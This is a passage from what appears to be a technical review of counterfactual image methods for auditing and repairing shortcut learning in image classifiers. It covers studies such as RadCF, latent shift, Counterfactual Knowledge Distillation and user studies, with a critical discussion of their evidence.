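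In the chest drain test at 100%, adding a drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, possibly because the removals were incomplete. Weng and colleagues report that most failed edits happen because the guidance stops as soon as the guiding classifier's prediction changes.

### Stress tests from captions

These tests start from a feature that someone already suspects. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of what to test by editing captions. One model captions a test photograph, a language model changes one thing in the caption, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match. The drop in a classifier's accuracy measures its sensitivity to that kind of change.

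About 600 sample edits from GPT-3.5 were used to fine-tune a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, as the caption editor. It produced about 35,000 edits of captions for ImageNet photographs. Of these, 14,100 changed the background, 7,100 an adjective, 6,200 the subject, 4,800 another object and 3,400 the medium, for instance from a photograph to a painting. One filter removed captions whose new words were too close in meaning to the photograph's label. Another used CLIP to check that the change in the picture matched the change in the caption.

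Accuracy dropped consistently across a varied set of ImageNet classifiers, and by more than with the baseline methods. One ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled but was highly sensitive to the breed of the dogs. Prabhu and colleagues could also look for edits that consistently changed the classifier's prediction within one class, which reveals possible shortcuts that nobody had listed.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the editor can also damage the picture or make its label false. One of the sample caption edits replaces a hockey puck with a basketball, and "puck" is an ImageNet class. If such an edit gets past the filter, a classifier that correctly recognises the basketball is marked wrong. The method is therefore better at finding possible shortcuts than at confirming them.

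### The RadCF audit

Xing and colleagues ran the most complete version of the procedure. They tested a classifier that detects effusion, with the X-ray view as the suspect feature. They planted a shortcut at ten strengths and included a control that uses no generator.

Ten training sets drawn from the NIH scans contained 4,945 to 5,904 images each. About half of the scans with effusion were taken from behind in the first set, and about 95% were in the last. In the first set, 17.9% of the scans from behind and 9.9% of those from the front showed effusion, compared with 81.0% and 0.6% in the last. This reverses the usual hospital pattern, in which radiographers scan the sickest patients from the front.

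At each level they trained a DenseNet-121 five times, each time holding out different patients. They then ran the classifier on three versions of every test scan: the original, a RadCF counterfactual with only the view changed, and a mirrored, slightly shifted or recoloured control. The main measure was how often the prediction for an altered scan differed from the prediction for the original.

For the view edits, this share rose from 11% when the link was weakest to 47% when it was strongest. The rank correlation between link strength and the share was 0.94, where 1 would mean the share rose at every step. The share stayed flat for the controls, so the classifiers were not just becoming more sensitive to any disturbance. On real scans, the AUC of all ten classifiers stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

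The generator was the same at every level, so it can't explain the rise, but it may explain part of the 11%. Changing the view means redrawing the whole chest, a much larger edit than the controls. In Xing and colleagues' separate generator tests, 99.6% of RadCF's view edits showed the requested view, but the effusion oracle's prediction matched the patient's record for only 72.6% of them. Some of the mismatches are the oracle's errors, and in others the generator may have added or removed fluid. The first training set was also slightly unbalanced, so the classifier trained on it may have learned a weak version of the shortcut.

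Xing and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals detect shortcut learning that standard accuracy measures miss. The AUC figures support this only in part. If the test scans had the same proportions as the last training set, a classifier that used only the view would reach an AUC of about 0.96. The classifiers scored far lower, so the link between view and label was probably weaker in the test scans than in the training scans, or absent. As the link in the training scans grew, the AUC on real scans also declined, though more slowly than the AUC on the edited scans, which fell towards chance.

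Still, an auditor with a single classifier would see only its AUC of 0.75. Six public models scored between 0.76 and 0.86 on NIH scans, so the classifier would look like a slightly weak effusion detector, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect that it relied on the view. If the test scans had carried the full link between view and effusion, the AUC would have looked excellent, as it did for the pacemakers, and the edits would have mattered even more.

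### Retraining on labelled counterfactuals

An edited image that exposes a shortcut can also help to remove it, if someone gives it the right label. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed this into a procedure called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. The procedure repeats these steps:

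1. SCE, the group's counterfactual method with a smoothed copy of the classifier, edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A "teacher" compares the two images and decides whether the feature that properly defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, the counterfactual joins the training data under its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data.

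For a smile classifier that relies on a copyright tag, SCE makes the tag bolder on an unsmiling face, and the classifier's prediction changes to "smiling". The teacher sees that the mouth hasn't changed, so the image is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". The original data had few unsmiling faces with bold tags, and the classifier now has to learn that a bold tag doesn't indicate a smile.

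In most of the experiments the teacher is a simulated user. It consists of an oracle classifier trained on data without the planted link, and a simple rule. If the oracle and the classifier agree on the edited image, the rule discards it. If they disagree, the image joins the training data. (The paper's prose also adds counterfactuals that really changed the class, under their new label, but its pseudocode does not.)

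Validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so accuracy on them doesn't reliably show whether the repair has worked. The procedure instead picks the version of the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy, which is the share of its counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

The next table gives the average accuracy over four groups, formed by the two classes with and without the shortcut. Every task except the follicles had 1,000 training images and a link of 0.96 between shortcut and label.

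| Task (shortcut) | Before repair | Best other method | Retraining on counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile (tag) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles (size) | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The follicle task comes from toxicity tests in which laboratories count two kinds of follicle in rat ovaries. The kinds differ in their cell layers, but the more developed kind is also usually larger, and the classifier used size. Before the repair, the counterfactuals changed the follicle's size, and afterwards they changed the cells inside it.

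Bender and colleagues note that the other methods had the advantage of perfect labels showing which images contained the shortcut. The oracle gives their own method at least as large an advantage, because it learned from data without the shortcut, and anyone who had such a classifier could use it directly instead of repairing a worse one. The human teacher is therefore the more realistic test. On Square images with a weaker link, human labels improved the classifier, though less than the oracle's did. When a teacher accepted or discarded images at random, the classifier's performance fell to chance, so the benefit comes from the labels and not from having more images.

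### How much the choice of method matters

The SCE paper by Bender and colleagues uses the same loop to compare counterfactual methods. Its measure, gain, is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

On the tagged faces, SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the errors, while DiME's removed 3.0%. A classifier that had been wrong on 50 of 100 faces would still be wrong on about 15 after SCE and on 48 or 49 after DiME. This fits the earlier finding that few of DiME's flips on these faces carried over to a second network. If an image only exploits a quirk in the classifier's weights, labeling it correctly gives the classifier little information about the tag.

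The Clever Hans paper repeats the comparison, and its accuracies can be converted to the same measure. A negative value means retraining made the classifier worse.

| Method | Tagged faces, SCE paper | Tagged faces, Clever Hans paper | Tissue, SCE paper | Tissue, Clever Hans paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 69.6% | 58.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| ACE | 37.8% | 57.6% | 7.0% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 8.3% | 18.9% | 16.3% | −10.1% |
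| DiME | 3.0% | 22.0% | −3.8% | −15.4% |

SCE comes first in every column, but the gains vary too much for any single figure to be dependable. In the Clever Hans paper, ACE does as well as SCE on the tagged faces. On the Square images, FastDiME's gain is −3.3% in one paper and about 76% in the other. Both papers come from the same group and use the same repair loop, so the differences probably reflect the training data and settings. The type of classifier also matters, as SCE's gain on the tagged faces fell to 30.9% with a vision transformer.

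### Adding the missing scans

Xing and colleagues knew the shortcut, so they didn't need a teacher. They generated copies of the training scans with the view changed, kept the effusion label, and added them to the training data. They compared this with two common remedies: duplicating scans with rare combinations of view and effusion, and randomly cropping, rotating, recolouring and partly erasing scans. All three methods produced training sets of the same size. This experiment is separate from the audit, so its change rates differ from the audit's 11% and 47%.

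| Training data | Change rate, weakest link | Change rate, middle | Change rate, strongest link | AUC on real scans, strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 | 0.703 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 | 0.734 |
| Random alterations | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| Counterfactuals added | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.712 |

Only the counterfactuals kept the change rate low at every level. Xing and colleagues made the training images with one version of RadCF and tested the result with another. This reduces the risk that the low rate only reflects a classifier that learned to ignore one generator's artifacts. But both versions were adapted to the NIH scans, so they may share some artifacts.

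The benefit on real scans was much smaller. The counterfactuals raised the AUC from 0.703 to 0.712, well within the variation between training runs, and duplicating the rare combinations raised it more. The AUC gap between scans taken from the front and from behind fell from 0.084 to 0.030 with duplication, but only to 0.071 with the counterfactuals. The retrained classifier responds less to an edited view, but it is less clear that it diagnoses patients better.

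### Where the procedure fails

A generator may fail to draw the suspect feature. When Xing and colleagues adapted RadCF to BRAX, another collection of chest X-rays, and taught it to add and remove medical devices, 72.9% of the edits showed the requested status. If a device changes a classifier's score by 0.40 and the failed edits change nothing, the measured average is 0.29. If the generator can't draw a feature at all, the average is zero, and the auditor would wrongly clear the classifier. Retraining on the generated images wouldn't help either, since none of them would show the feature.

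The generator may also have the bias it is supposed to expose. Suppose most patients with a pacemaker in its training data had an enlarged heart. When it removes the pacemaker, it may also shrink the heart, which lowers the score for a valid medical reason. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the classifier that guides the edits only on patients with the disease, so that pacemakers were no longer correlated with illness. They also confined each edit to a small area. These measures don't guarantee that only the intended feature changes. On one face they show, every method they tested changed more than the smile.

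The same fault produces wrong labels when counterfactuals are used for repair. If an edit meant to change only the view also removes the fluid, the edited scan is added to the training data with the label "effusion" even though it shows none.

Finally, the teacher must know what defines the class. A person can spot a copyright tag without training, but telling the follicles apart requires knowing about their cell layers. A teacher who, like the classifier, judged follicles by size would accept every counterfactual that changed only the size. The feedback accuracy would then be high, and the procedure would select a classifier that still relied on the shortcut.

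## Counterfactual images for medical classifiers

As with the rat follicles, it takes a specialist to judge what an edit has changed in most medical images. These images are also hard for counterfactual methods in other ways.

The signs of disease are often small. A pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, may show only as a thin line at the edge of the lung. An autoencoder can lose that line, and shrinking the image to 224 by 224 pixels for a classifier may also remove it.

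Medical images are also scarce, and they differ between hospitals. Xing and colleagues point out that privacy constraints make it hard to pool collections, that the same anatomy looks different across scanners and imaging protocols, and that recorded labels are often imperfect indicators of disease. They therefore adapted RadCF to each new collection instead of training it from scratch.

Medicine also has advantages. Experts have names for most of what they see in a scan, and labels can often come from a test more reliable than the scan itself.

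### Swelling in the retina

Diabetic macular oedema, the retinal disease from the StylEx experiments, thickens the macula, the central part of the retina. The reference test is a three-dimensional scan called optical coherence tomography (OCT). OCT is expensive and not available everywhere, so screening usually relies on a colour photograph of the retina. A photograph doesn't show thickness directly, so graders look for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat that often accompany the swelling.

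In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) tried to explain a puzzling result from earlier work. A network trained on photographs with the graders' labels had an AUC of 0.74, but the same network trained on the same photographs with labels from OCT reached 0.85. The photographs must therefore contain some evidence of swelling that the graders were not using.

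The data were 7,072 photographs, each with an OCT scan taken at the same time. The researchers first cropped the photographs to circles of different sizes, centred on either the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) or the fovea (the small dark pit in the middle of the macula), and trained a new network on each of the 16 cropped datasets. Most of the information was around the fovea. Grad-CAM heat maps were consistent with this, as the network trained on OCT labels responded to the macula and the one trained on graders' labels responded to the exudates.

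To find out what was different there, they trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two sets of images without needing matched pairs. One generator learned to remove swelling from retina images, and the other learned to add it. A cycle loss, like the one in Progressive Exaggeration, kept the edits reversible. They also gave each generator a direct path from input to output, so that it could copy every pixel unrelated to the disease.

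They then applied the same translation up to four times in a row to exaggerate its effect. The generators consistently made two changes. They added or removed hard exudates, as expected, and they made the area around the fovea brighter when adding the disease and darker when removing it. People could see the second change only after repeated translation, preferably in a video, although one translation seemed to be enough to sway a separately trained classifier.

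A faint change that sways a classifier could be an adversarial pattern, so Narayanaswamy and colleagues ran a test without the generator. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea in the original photographs and computed the average red, green and blue inside each one. They then trained two simple classifiers on these numbers and on whether the eye had exudates. The table shows AUC in percent.

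| Input | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average colours around the fovea | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Presence of hard exudates | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Both | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| Full network on the image | | 84.7 |

With both inputs, the small network achieves about 93% of the full network's improvement over random guessing. A version of the full network that also learned to predict other patient data scored higher, at 89, so the simple features leave more unexplained than the table suggests.

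Whether the brightening is a new sign is less certain. The colour averages also reflect how much yellow the exudates add and how close it is to the fovea, whereas the other input records only whether exudates are present. Some of the eight-point gain may come from this extra detail about a known sign. Testing the colour averages only on eyes without exudates would separate the two explanations.

The CycleGAN also learned from the two sets of photographs and never received the classifier's output, so its edits show how the sets differ. Narayanaswamy and colleagues linked the edits to the classifier afterwards by checking that its AUC fell as they translated the images. That link can be weak, because an ordinary CycleGAN very often fails to change the classifier's answer. *GANterfactual*, a method for pneumonia X-rays, therefore adds a loss that trains the CycleGAN to produce images the classifier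 assigns to the other class.

### Latent shift on chest X-rays

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, wanted a method that would work with any existing classifier and avoid the difficulties of training a GAN. They trained a plain autoencoder on four collections of chest X-rays. To explain a prediction, they compute the gradient of the classifier's score f with respect to the latent code z once, and then move along it in a straight line:

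$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}\qquad\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda)$$

Here D is the decoder, and λ sets the direction and length of the step. If the gradient has a length of 0.05, the score changes by about 0.0025 for each unit of λ, so a λ of −120 lowers it by about 0.30, provided the slope stays the same. Decoding the codes for a range of λ values gives the frames of a short video in which, for example, an enlarged heart shrinks. All the frames show the same change at different strengths, which makes the video easy to follow. But because the method uses a single gradient, it can't adjust if the slope changes along the way.

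A larger latent code gave more accurate copies but, unexpectedly, turned the edits into scattered spots with no clear relation to the disease. With a smaller code, the edits changed the size of the heart, but if the code was too small, the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. The generator that does best on the composition test therefore may not give the best explanations.

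The autoencoder also lowered the classifiers' scores, even when the image was not edited. Cohen and colleagues ran three classifiers on 500 X-rays for each disease, before and after compression. The average score fell by 0.12 for patients with the disease and by 0.04 for those without it. The largest drop was in one classifier's score for fluid around the lungs, which fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Higher scores have further to fall, but the larger average drop for patients with the disease also suggests that the autoencoder blurs some signs of disease.

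In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) used a GAN, adapting their earlier method, Progressive Exaggeration, to medical images. According to Kelly and colleagues, the GAN was designed to preserve rare but clinically important details, which an audit would otherwise miss.

### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

Cohen and colleagues tested whether latent shift helps doctors notice when a classifier is wrong. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 chest X-rays, 40 for each of six findings that a classifier had predicted. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5 twice, once with three gradient-based heat maps and once with the latent-shift video and its heat map.

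A perfect explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. On a five-point scale, the videos raised confidence by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for false positives, an increase that could easily be chance (p = 0.57). The gap between the two therefore widened by only 0.11 points. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for false positives raise concerns about overconfidence, though some of the dataset's labels may have been wrong.

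*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, gives the results for each finding. For a mass (a large abnormal spot in the lung), confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. For atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. The gap between confidence in correct and false predictions must have stayed about the same on average for the other four findings, so these two account for practically the whole gain. Each figure is based on only 40 pairs of ratings, and the two findings were singled out after the results were known, so the pattern needs to be tested in a second study.

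The experiment has other limits. One reader's initials match a co-author's, and both readers could tell which method they were using. The study also measured confidence in predictions, which is different from making a diagnosis, and didn't measure whether the radiologists would have treated any patient differently.

The radiologists' comments are more informative than their ratings. One radiologist noticed that the classifier sometimes predicted a mass correctly while the video left a large mass unchanged. The other was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax only because the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the leaked air. In some X-rays labelled "mass", the video shrank a port, a small device under the skin through which patients receive drugs. The radiologist could see from this that the classifier had not found a mass.

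### Known signs, shortcuts and new signs

In *Explaining counterfactual images*, Traynis (2023) describes a method for skin photographs in which a generative model produces counterfactuals that change the classifier's output, and physicians identify the medically meaningful features that changed. This makes it possible to audit how the classifier reaches its answers. The physicians may find a sign of the disease, a feature that should not influence the diagnosis, or a change they cannot interpret, and each of these findings needs different evidence.

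Evidence for a known sign usually comes from experts recognising the change. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applied a method based on StylEx to chest X-ray classifiers and asked radiologists from a university hospital whether the edits were clinically relevant. This check is more convincing if the radiologists don't know which disease the edit was supposed to show. Measuring the sign also helps. For example, radiologists judge an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, so an auditor can check whether the edits change this ratio.

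Another check is whether the edit falls where experts have outlined the disease. Murtaza (2026, *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*) trained a modified CycleGAN on X-rays with and without tuberculosis and on brain scans with and without a tumour. One generator removes the disease, and a second produces a map of changes that restores the original image when added to the healthy version. The table compares these maps with the experts' outlines. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the map and outline share, divided by the total area they cover. The Dice score is similar, and a perfect match scores 100 on both.

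| Method | Tuberculosis, IoU | Tuberculosis, Dice | Brain tumour, IoU | Brain tumour, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM heat map | 19.7 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 32.3 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| VA-GAN, an earlier GAN | 29.2 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.2 |
| Murtaza's GAN | 74.7 | 81.5 | 91.4 | 94.0 |

Murtaza's maps match the outlines best on both datasets, though they barely beat VA-GAN on tumours. VA-GAN's IoU and Dice scores for tuberculosis can't both be right, because an average IoU of 29.2 allows an average Dice score of at most about 45. Murtaza's lead on tuberculosis may therefore be smaller than it looks.

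More importantly, the method learns only from the labels, as He and Gori's does, so it shows where the disease is and doesn't explain a separate classifier. An auditor can learn about a classifier from the overlap between the edits and an expert's outline only if the edits depend on that classifier. They did in the study by Cohen and colleagues, where the overlap for pneumothorax was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A random map would get the same score if the outlines covered 4% of the image. The classifier nevertheless had an AUC of 0.78. Cohen and colleagues mention several possible causes of the low overlap, including irrelevant features, faulty outlines and a second disease that often occurs with pneumothorax.

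The chest tube is a likely shortcut because doctors insert it to treat a pneumothorax they have already diagnosed. To confirm this, an auditor needs to show that the classifier responds to the tube itself. Removing the tube with a generator may not be enough, since the generator could also alter the lung. The auditor can also compare real X-rays of patients who have a tube but whose lung has recovered with those of patients who have an untreated pneumothorax. A classifier that relies on the tube will give high scores to the first group and low scores to the second, who are the most important patients to find.

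The port is harder to classify. The classifier may mistake it for a mass because it is dense and roundish. But many people with ports are having chemotherapy, and cancer patients are more likely to have a mass, so the classifier may also have learned that ports predict masses. If other small dense objects, such as a coin or an electrode, raise the score as much as a port does, the first explanation is more likely. Sharper images might help correct the first error, and training on more X-rays of ports without masses would help correct the second.

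A possibly new sign, like the brightening around the fovea, needs the most evidence. It has to predict the disease in new patients, ideally from other hospitals with other cameras, and add predictive information to the signs doctors already use. The label should come from a test that doesn't depend on the image. Narayanaswamy and colleagues had such a label, and their colour averages did add predictive information to the exudates. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and brightness could also reflect the camera, the lighting or the patient's age. They suggest a physical explanation, that darkening accentuates the dip in a normal fovea, and that this dip would be less pronounced in a swollen retina. Even if all of this holds up, it would only show that brightness is a sign of the disease. Showing that the classifier uses it would require changing the brightness of real photographs and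 recording the logit.

### An edit built from the classifier's own evidence

All of these studies except the test with colour averages depend on a generator. In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues argued that a viewer can't tell from an edited scan whether it reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about how scans look, or a quirk of the search.

Their alternative uses only the classifier and its training images. In outline, it works as follows for a brain scan that the classifier labels "no tumour":

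1. In advance, a tool called ReX takes every training scan that the classifier labels "tumour", covers parts of it with a constant value and records the label each time. This yields a small set of pixels that is enough for the label "tumour". A stricter version, the "complete explanation", also requires that covering these pixels removes the label.
2. For the new scan, the method finds the most similar of these training scans.
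3. It lists the pixel values in that scan's set, without duplicates, in order of size.
4. It places a small rectangle at the corresponding position in the new scan and moves the pixels inside it step by step towards the nearest values on the list, until the classifier answers "tumour".
5. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. If every size fails within a set distance from the original, it returns nothing.

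Kelly and colleagues tested this method on 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative, including some with a tumour that the classifier had missed. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the label and stayed within a set LPIPS distance of the original. With complete explanations, 85% of the brain edits succeeded at a limit of 0.25, and 67% of the skin edits at 0.48. At these limits the method did better than a GAN and a diffusion model. At larger limits on the skin photographs, both generators did better than the method because they could replace much more of the picture.

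The GAN's results support the objection. Its edited images resembled each other much more than the originals did, so it seems to have learned one standard transformation and applied it to every patient. A radiologist would learn little about the classifier from such images. However, the GAN and the diffusion model used default settings, and for the brain scans they were trained on data from about 88 patients. The comparison shows that generators trained this way explain classifiers poorly, but it is weaker evidence about a generator such as RadCF, which is first trained on a large collection and then adapted to a smaller one.

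Researchers can also limit the generator's influence without giving up the generator. Cohen and colleagues used the same autoencoder to explain two heart classifiers, so any difference between the edits must come from the classifiers. The edits for one changed mainly the right side of the heart, while those for the other changed both sides. The team also replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The latent-shift maps changed faster than any of the gradient-based heat maps, which shows that the latent-shift maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

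The result of Kelly and colleagues' method also depends on the choice of training scan, the shape of the patch and the constant value that ReX uses to cover pixels. A scan with blocks of constant value is also unlike any real scan. The method smooths the patch after the classifier's label has changed, and the published procedure doesn't check the label again after smoothing, so an auditor should do so.

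The greater limitation is that the method can make an area as bright as a tumour but can't draw a tumour's edge, its texture or the way it pushes the surrounding tissue aside, because it keeps a list of values and discards their arrangement. If the classifier relies mainly on brightness, the patch shows this more clearly than a realistic tumour would, but if it relies on shape, the method may find only a large patch or nothing. An expert also can't tell whether a grey patch represents a sign of disease, a shortcut or something new, because the patch doesn't depict anything.

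Giving up realism is therefore reasonable for finding how little it takes to change the classifier's answer, but a poor choice for finding which medical feature the classifier uses. Kelly and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether clinicians find the patches useful.

### Why an edited scan is not a forecast

Medical counterfactuals are easy to misread because they often look like the course of an illness. In a latent-shift video, an enlarged heart shrinks as if the patient were recovering. Four successive translations of a healthy retina look like stages of a worsening disease. But λ and the number of translations measure how far the algorithm has changed the image, and neither corresponds to elapsed time. The fourth translation exaggerates the faint change in the first so that people can see it.

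Editing the image also does not change the disease. Suppose a classifier predicts pneumothorax from the chest tube, and its score is low for an edited X-ray of the same patient without the tube. This correctly explains the classifier, but it would be dangerous as medical advice, because removing the tube from the patient could let the lung collapse again. In a less extreme case, a network trained on graders' labels may predict no swelling once the exudates are edited out of a retinal photograph, even though the retina itself could be as thick as before.

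The method also doesn't require the changes to follow a realistic course of disease. It searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision, and real illnesses don't develop that way.

Readers are probably most likely to mistake a counterfactual image for evidence about treatment when the classifier predicts the future, such as the risk of dying within five years. Cohen and colleagues note that the causes behind such a prediction are often unknown, and they suggest using counterfactuals to find out which features the classifier relies on. If the edit for "low risk" shows a smaller heart, the classifier associates smaller hearts with survival, but a treatment that shrinks the heart wouldn't necessarily lengthen the patient's life.

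A causal generator such as RadCF comes closer to a forecast but still doesn't produce one. Xing and colleagues give the example of using counterfactual models to ask how a disease would progress under a different treatment, but their own model has no input for treatment or time. They state that changing a patient's age is a way to ask how the X-ray would look if the patient were older, and doesn't represent a clinical action. Forecasting would require scans of the same patients over time, records of their treatment, and a comparison of the model's predictions with later scans.

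## Whether counterfactual images help people understand a classifier

Only experiments with people show how often people understand a counterfactual image correctly, and researchers rarely run them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which fewer than a third reported any test with users and about 7% compared competing methods.

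### What researchers measure

"Understanding a classifier" can mean several abilities, and a participant can do well on most of the tests for the wrong reason.

| Outcome | Typical task | How to do well without understanding the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the answer | Say which class the classifier will give an image | Recognise the object oneself, if the classifier is usually right |
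| Naming the features | Describe what the classifier looks at | Guess from common sense |
| Spotting a bias | Say whether it relies on, for instance, the background | Suspect everything |
| Learning the task | Tell two species of bird apart | Learn the real difference, which the classifier may not use |
| Satisfaction and trust | Rate the explanation or the classifier | Enjoy a clear picture |

The StylEx recognition study tested something weaker than any of the first four, because its participants only had to recognise which attribute an animation changed.

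User satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and others on a simulated app that advised diabetics about insulin. Counterfactual explanations didn't improve participants' predictions compared with no explanation, and they followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

### Sorted images against counterfactuals

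Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether people can spot a classifier's bias. To know the right answers, they wrote a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal from eight blocks. In "Peeky", one pair of legs sits towards the middle of the body, and in "Stretchy" it sits outwards. The program also controls the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks (from cubes to balls), its posture and the background colour.

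Leg position runs from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so leg position doesn't determine the class between those values. In that range, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could use colour to help tell them apart. They made shape random in the same range, but elsewhere Peekies were mostly cubic and Stretchies mostly round. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

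They trained a classifier on these animals, then redrew single animals with one property changed and recorded the classifier's output. The first two number columns below give the share of predictions that flipped and R², the share of the logit's change that a straight line explains. An R² near 0 means the property moves the logit up or down at random. The other columns give the share of participants who correctly judged whether the classifier uses the property.

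| Property | Flips | R² | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture (bending and one rotation) | 3.5–3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| All five properties | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

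Each participant saw one of three displays. The baseline, which needs no explanation method, was a grid of 50 animals in five columns, sorted by the classifier's logit from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy.

The counterfactual display also held 50 images, with each row showing one animal at several logit values. The classifier was an invertible network φ followed by a linear layer with weights w, so the researchers could compute each edit exactly:

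$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)\qquad\qquad \Delta\text{logit}=\alpha\,w^{\top}w$$

One network therefore served as both classifier and generator, which is close to the best case for a counterfactual method because there was no reconstruction loss and no second model to add its own biases.

The third display showed concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activations, each as a row of five images with the matching regions highlighted.

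Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and tests in advance. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees online, 80 for each display, and trained them with three short videos and comprehension quizzes. Participants marked each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier and justified their answers. After the researchers excluded people whose answers were copied or badly confused, 71 remained for the sorted images, 62 for the counterfactuals and 59 for the concepts. In a preliminary study with 50 people, only 49% found the colour bias from sorted images, so a better explanation could have raised that share.

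Overall, the counterfactuals did about as well as the sorted images. The 3.7-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.44), and the effect size r was 0.09 out of a maximum of 1. Participants who saw concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing and far worse than the baseline (r = 0.78).

Counterfactuals helped more people find the leg position and the colour bias, which was harder to see, but also led more people to wrongly blame the background, a difference that the averages don't show. Sixt and colleagues did not preregister these comparisons, and the colour and background differences only just pass the usual significance threshold (p = 0.033 for both). If they are real, an auditor might accept the extra false suspicions, because a control edit can rule them out, whereas a bias that nobody noticed would not be investigated.

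Participants' written justifications explain their errors about the background. The counterfactuals changed the background colour by only 0.045, compared with 0.66 for leg position on the same scale. Twenty-nine participants reported seeing no change in the background. Of the 21 who saw one, 12 concluded that the background mattered, which would account for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers. The other nine thought the change was too small to matter. An entangled edit can therefore mislead people even when it is barely visible.

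With every display, many participants expected a relevant property to hold in all images, so a single blue Stretchy convinced them that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Some users of the sorted images were also puzzled when an animal with obvious legs appeared in the "unsure" column.

The questionnaire named the five properties, which helped participants with all three displays. Someone auditing a face classifier has no such list, and sorting 50 photographs may work less well for them because faces differ in far more ways than the blocks do.

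### Teaching people to recognise birds

The auklet and cormorant example in the first section comes from a method by Goyal and colleagues that uses no generator. The method takes a photograph of the target class and the original photograph, and compares the network's internal features for each. It replaces patches of the original's features with patches from the target's, always choosing the swap that most raises the target class's score, until the predicted class changes. The viewer sees the matching regions highlighted in both photographs.

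Goyal and colleagues used these highlights to teach people to tell species apart. In each session, a participant trained on nine photographs of two species, then classified five new ones from memory. After a wrong answer in training, the control group learned only that the answer was wrong, while the others also saw either a Grad-CAM heat map or the counterfactual regions. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who completed an average of 6.2 sessions each.

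Participants' test accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with counterfactuals. The confidence level for the advantage of counterfactuals over no explanations was 87%, short of the usual 95%. For their advantage over Grad-CAM it was 51%, so a gap that size would arise about half the time between equally good methods. In a smaller study, nine people without a machine learning background scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the main design needed more than 100 participants.

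The control group is fair because it saw the same example photographs. But learning to identify birds is different from understanding the classifier. A student who looks at the beak will do better on the test even if the classifier depends on the water behind the bird.

### Predicting a pneumonia classifier's answers

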